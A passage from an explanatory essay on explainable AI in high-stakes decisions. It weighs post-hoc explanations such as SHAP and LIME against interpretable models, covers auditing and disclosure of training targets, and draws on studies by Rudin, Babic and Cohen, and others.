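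A lender would be breaking Regulation B if it justified a decision with factors it had not scored and presented them as the explanation. The applicant could check that every statement in the lender's letter was correct and still not discover the violation.

Zhou and Joachims then asked whether an auditor who could see everyone's decisions and justifications would notice the deceit. For each justification, they calculated what share of the defendants it could apply to had received the decision it supported. A low share means that the same reason often fitted people who received a different decision. The average was 67.1 per cent for COMPAS and 61.7 per cent for the system based on race. An auditor who saw only the lower figure would have no reason to be alarmed. Even the system with perfect foresight averaged only 66.8 per cent, because any explanation limited to three facts is too simple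 to fit every case. Contradictions between letters can therefore come from honest simplification as well as from deceit.

### What would access for auditors change?

The clearest sign of discrimination in Zhou and Joachims's study appeared when they allowed the justifications to mention race. The average for the system based on race rose from 61.7 to 92.3 per cent. For COMPAS it rose only from 67.1 to 68.7 per cent, and for the other two systems it rose by about one point or less. An auditor who has the decisions and the facts about each person can make this comparison without any explanation from the company. Zhou and Joachims conclude that outside audits across many cases are a better check on a system than the reasons its owner gives.

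The test worked so well partly because the system used only race. With a subtler system, the jump would be smaller and hard to interpret, because race can improve the fit just by being correlated with something the system uses, as with ProPublica's model of COMPAS. The comparison is a good way to decide which systems to investigate, but it can't establish on its own which criteria they used.

Lending data are also harder to get than Florida court records. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, with exceptions such as mortgages. According to the CFPB, a rule it issued in May 2026 also removed the reasons for denial from the data lenders must report on small business loans. Reporting them would have let outsiders compare the reasons a lender gave similar businesses, much as the hundred applicants could compare their letters.

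Letting an auditor run the model would help more. A rejected applicant can't apply again as somebody else, but an auditor can submit the same application with a different postcode and see whether the decision changes. She also needs some assurance that she is testing the model the lender really uses, because a dishonest lender could give her a different one. She could check it against logs of past decisions, which the real model should reproduce.

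Finding out whether a lender picks its explanations to suit itself would require records of how it chose them, including the reference profile, the way it grouped features into factors, and any methods it tried and dropped. A lender that fixed its method in advance and used it for everyone could still have chosen a convenient one, but it could not choose a new one for each awkward case. Companies will object that such records reveal trade secrets. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is a reasonable answer, because it lets an authority or a court examine the records in confidence.

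An auditor with full access to the lender in Shanklin and colleagues' example could confirm that it had calculated every Shapley value correctly. She still could not determine whether the notice should have cited utilisation, because the regulation leaves the meaning of "principal" open.

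## Would models that need no separate explanation solve the problem?

A lender that uses a simple scorecard doesn't need Shapley values to work out why it refused someone. Rudin thinks organisations should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models like this, which people can follow for themselves, instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that a separate explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. The explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and its readers can't tell which.

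### Is a separate explanation bound to be wrong?

The first step holds for surrogate models. If a simple rule gave the same output as the black box for every possible applicant, the lender could replace the black box with the rule.

Many explanations, however, are narrower. "You would have got the loan if you had used less of your credit" is about one person, and the lender can check it by running the model again. This explanation may be completely true even though it could never replace the model, so Rudin's argument shows only that explanations like it are incomplete.

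Incompleteness can still be a serious fault. In an example from Rudin, software highlighted nearly the same regions of a dog photograph to explain the label "Siberian husky" as to explain "transverse flute". The highlights showed which parts of the picture mattered but not how the classifier used them.

For the second step, Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. A tenth of the explanations are wrong, and because nobody knows which ones, nobody can trust any of them. Worse, if a lender refuses 10 in every 100 applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has 90 per cent fidelity but is wrong about every refused applicant. Even a surrogate that matches every decision may cite the wrong feature, as the bank's explanation did in the company town.

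The lender is better placed than Rudin suggests, though. It can run the surrogate and the black box on the same application and discard the explanation if their outputs differ. This check will catch the disagreements that Rudin's 10 per cent refers to, but not a false reason for a matching output. The applicant can't run either model, so the second step holds for them.

### Are such explanations insincere?

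Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, call the explanations that tools such as LIME and SHAP produce "insincere-by-design". They mean that the software finds a reason that fits a decision after the decision has been made, and people then present it as the actual reason. The term does not imply that the software intends to deceive anyone.

They compare the software to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the lack of a diploma was the reason. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, the lack of a blue T-shirt would have fitted the decisions just as well.

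The comparison is fair to a surrogate fitted to past decisions, but less fair to LIME, which reruns the model on altered copies of the case. A clerk working like LIME would give the judge the same file with a diploma added, then with a blue T-shirt added, and see whether either changed the ruling. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's default version for tabular data gives an unused feature almost no weight under certain conditions, so Babic and Cohen's claim that explanation software cannot tell the diploma from the T-shirt is too strong.

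Their other main example is a better criticism of LIME. An imaginary law school uses a neural network to choose students by their admission test scores and college grades. On a graph of scores against grades, a curve separates the applicants it admits from those it rejects. The explanation replaces the curve with a straight line that is accurate for average applicants. An applicant who scored 175 out of 180 and relied on that line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4.

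LIME would fit a separate linear formula for each applicant, but Babic and Cohen object that applicants would then receive formulas that contradict each other. The formulas can differ and still be accurate, because the same improvement in a grade can change the model's output a lot for one applicant and only a little for another. A formula becomes misleading when a student uses it to plan an improvement large enough to take her outside the range where it is accurate, or when the school calls it the admissions rule.

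Whether an approximation is insincere therefore depends largely on what the organisation claims about it. Rudin suggests calling approximations "trends" or "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. These labels would give readers less cause to mistake an approximation for the system's actual rule, though they would not correct a false reason.

### What can an approximation teach a doctor?

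*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), the preprint of the article cited earlier, argues that even an approximation of a system's reasoning can give doctors a functional understanding of the system, meaning they know how its outputs change when its inputs change. Scientists also learn from models they know to be false, such as calculations that ignore air resistance. A doctor who can predict how a system will respond to a new test result can better decide how much weight to give its advice.

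Suppose a doctor learns from an explanation that, for patients similar to hers, each extra 10 points of blood pressure raises the system's estimate of risk by 2 percentage points. If she suspects that a reading is 5 points too high, she can expect the corrected estimate to be about 1 percentage point lower. The same approximation might be badly wrong for someone whose blood pressure is 60 points lower. It is most useful when the doctor applies it only to cases close to the original and has other evidence to check the system's advice against. Doctors often have such evidence, but people who receive refusal letters usually don't.

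Hatherley and colleagues don't claim that these explanations are enough by themselves. They recommend combining them with information about the system's reliability and with "institutional explanations", which cover how its designers built it and what they did to avoid bias.

They also suspect critics of a double standard, since people rely on human experts whose explanations often fail to describe how they reached their judgements. Babic and Cohen reply that the law tolerates this in judges because judges may be unable to find out what moved them, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. An interpretable model's owner can state the real reasons, so people are entitled to demand them. This is a good reply when an interpretable model would do the job about as well as a black box. It is much weaker when no such model exists, because the black box's owner, like the judge, may be unable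 to find out the real reasons.

### How much accuracy would organisations lose?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data, such as tables of meaningful features like age or number of arrests. One of her examples is a list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

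The rules look like something a person made up, but a program called CORELS chose them by finding the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce errors by at least 1 percentage point to be worth adding. A three-rule list that is wrong in 34 per cent of cases would score 0.37, which is better than the 0.375 of a four-rule list that is wrong in 33.5 per cent.

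On the Florida data, the CORELS list was about as accurate as COMPAS. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, but it doesn't test whether complexity would. Rudin also cites two more relevant studies, which found that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted new arrests about equally well.

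Rudin has similar evidence from other fields. In 2018 the credit scoring company FICO held a competition in which teams had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes, and one by a team that included Rudin won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different methods varied by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Because the researchers could understand the results, they found mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

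Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and nearly all of it concerns structured data. For photographs, she describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in the training images. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, but they are harder to train.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect good interpretable models to exist. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models to predict about equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. This seems plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a simple model for any particular task. Equally accurate models can also produce different decisions for the same applicant, so a bank that replaced its black box with an interpretable model could use it to explain future refusals, but not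 those the black box had already made.

### Turning explanations into predictors

A study from September 2026 puts some figures on the choice. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turned each explanation into a set of curves, one for each feature, showing how much each value raises or lowers the prediction. For a new case, they added up the contributions:

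prediction = average + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ),

where cⱼ is the curve for feature j. If the average risk is 20 per cent, and a patient's age adds 5 points, her blood sugar adds 10 and her weight subtracts 3, the rebuilt prediction is 32 per cent.

They compared these predictors with four kinds of black box and with an interpretable model that also adds up one curve per feature but learns the curves directly from the data. The table shows how well each predicted the real outcomes. AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects are two other ways of drawing a curve for each feature.

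| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, on average | 0.917 |
| Interpretable model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Simple linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view, though they don't claim to settle the matter. The black boxes were the most accurate, and the best explanations conveyed nearly as much about the outcome as the interpretable model did. An organisation could therefore use a black box for its extra accuracy and lose little of the information an interpretable model would have provided.

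The black boxes were more accurate than the interpretable model, but only slightly. Out of 1,000 pairs of cases, they would put about 917 in the right order, compared with about 900 for the interpretable model. Unlike the rules in the CORELS list, that model could not represent features that matter only in combination, so a better interpretable model might have narrowed the gap. The datasets covered subjects such as diabetes, spam and wine quality, and the gap could be larger or smaller in lending or bail decisions.

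The second half of their argument is weaker, because predicting the outcome well does not show that an explanation is true of the black box. A more direct measure is how much of the variation in the black boxes' own outputs each rebuilt predictor reproduced, which was about 80 per cent for SHAP, the highest, and 54 per cent for LIME. Matching outputs is also weak evidence about which features a model used, as the company town example illustrates.

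Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary. This guarantee doesn't hold when features are correlated, as they nearly always are in real data. They also left out one dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on one model that the error dominated the averages. Their measure doesn't test whether people can understand an explanation, so one spread over forty features could still score well.

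A bank or hospital would learn more from a comparison on its own data than from an average over unrelated datasets. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Her stronger proposal would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Babic and Cohen oppose a general requirement because it might hold back innovation, but they tentatively support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or fair procedures are at stake. The reporting rule seems a sensible start, since it would show how much accuracy each black box adds. An organisation might put little effort into the interpretable model, though Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this.

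### Can an interpretable model have the wrong label?

Suppose a hospital replaces its black-box model with a scorecard that gives 3 points for heart failure, 2 for each hospital stay last year and 1 for every five prescriptions. The developer fitted the points to next year's spending, with each point representing about $2,000 in predicted spending, but the card is headed "Need score". A patient with heart failure, one hospital stay and ten prescriptions gets 7 points. A nurse can check every point and explain the total. If she then tells a patient with 4 points that the card rated him as less ill, she is making the same mistake as the staff who used the cost-prediction algorithm.

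Rudin recommends scoring systems with whole-number points, which doctors have long used and which are easy to follow. But such a scorecard could hide its objective better than a more complicated formula would. A nurse who saw a formula produce 14,000 dollars would at least wonder what the dollars were for, but points have no units, so someone still has to tell the nurse what they measure.

The card does make a bad objective easier to suspect. If the card subtracted a point for missed appointments, the nurse might ask why patients who miss them need less help. She would have no such clue if every item looked like a sign of illness, as heart failure and hospital stays do.

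An interpretable model also makes it easier to find a wrong entry in a file. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. With three entries the chance is about 3 per cent, and the person affected can check them all.

Rudin's list of rules avoids the hospital card's fault because the words "predict arrest" state what it predicts. If a court replaced those words with "dangerous", the rules would classify everyone as before, but the court would be claiming to have measured something else.

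### Publishing the target, the data and the threshold

The most direct remedy for a wrong label is to publish what the developer trained the model to predict, what data it learned from and how the organisation set the threshold. This information should appear beside the score and any account of the features, where staff will see it. A hospital might publish the following:

| Item | Example | False statement it would expose |
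|---|---|---|
| Training target | Total medical spending in the next 12 months | "You ranked lower because you are less ill" |
| Training data | Two years of insurance claims, with no blood tests | "Your blood tests lowered your score" |
| Threshold | The 30 highest scores, because there are 30 places | "You did not meet the clinical criteria" |

Disclosing the training target works for black boxes as well as interpretable models, and companies would have less reason to resist it than a ban on black boxes. Rudin acknowledges that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a simple public model replaced its product. Disclosing that a model predicts "medical spending in the next 12 months" reveals very little about its formula. The institutional explanations that Hatherley and colleagues recommend would be a natural place to state the target, but a general account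 of a system's design could easily omit it, so any disclosure rule should explicitly require it.

Disclosing a model's training target would not make spending a good measure of need or reveal which features mattered most in a particular case. Staff might also ignore the disclosure, as some doctors largely ignored the faithfulness scores in the X-ray experiment. Disclosure would help least with a general-purpose language model that a bank asks to judge loan applications. Nobody trained such a model to predict defaults, so the bank's instructions would probably be more informative than the training target.

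### When is a justification enough?

Muralidharan and colleagues argued that Hal needed good grounds for his treatment, whether or not the software had relied on them. Babic and Cohen discuss a similar argument by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield about a bank whose black-box model rejects a loan application. In her view, the bank may cite any legitimate reason that is consistent with the facts, such as a low credit score, even if it doesn't know why the model rejected the application.

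A justification is enough for Hal because he uses it to make the decision himself. It is also enough if a review board reopens a refused application and decides it from the beginning on stated grounds.

The argument fails when the decision has already been made and the person needs to plan around it. Suppose the bank's model turned an applicant down because of her postcode, but the bank cites her low credit score. She spends two years improving the score, applies again and is turned down again. Hatherley and colleagues accept this point and describe a manager who rejects a proposal because it threatens his own role but blames the budget. The budget may be a good reason to reject it, but finding more money would not change his mind.

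Babic and Cohen give an example with higher stakes. Two pilots fly one behind the other, and the first slows down because of thick cloud but tells the second that the gap between them had grown too large. Either would have been a good reason to slow down. But the next time they meet thick cloud, the second pilot won't expect the first to slow down, and they may collide.

Accepting any good justification also makes discrimination harder to detect. Babic and Cohen imagine a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and cites their lack of remorse, but never holds a lack of remorse against White defendants. Each sentence may look defensible on its own. Zhou and Joachims's results suggest that a decision-maker could usually find such a reason easily.

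A bank could make its justification more useful by committing to it. If it cites a low credit score, it could promise to approve the applicant once her score reaches 700. She would then know what to do to get the loan. The score might still not be why the bank first refused her, and in that case US law would not allow the bank to present it as a reason.
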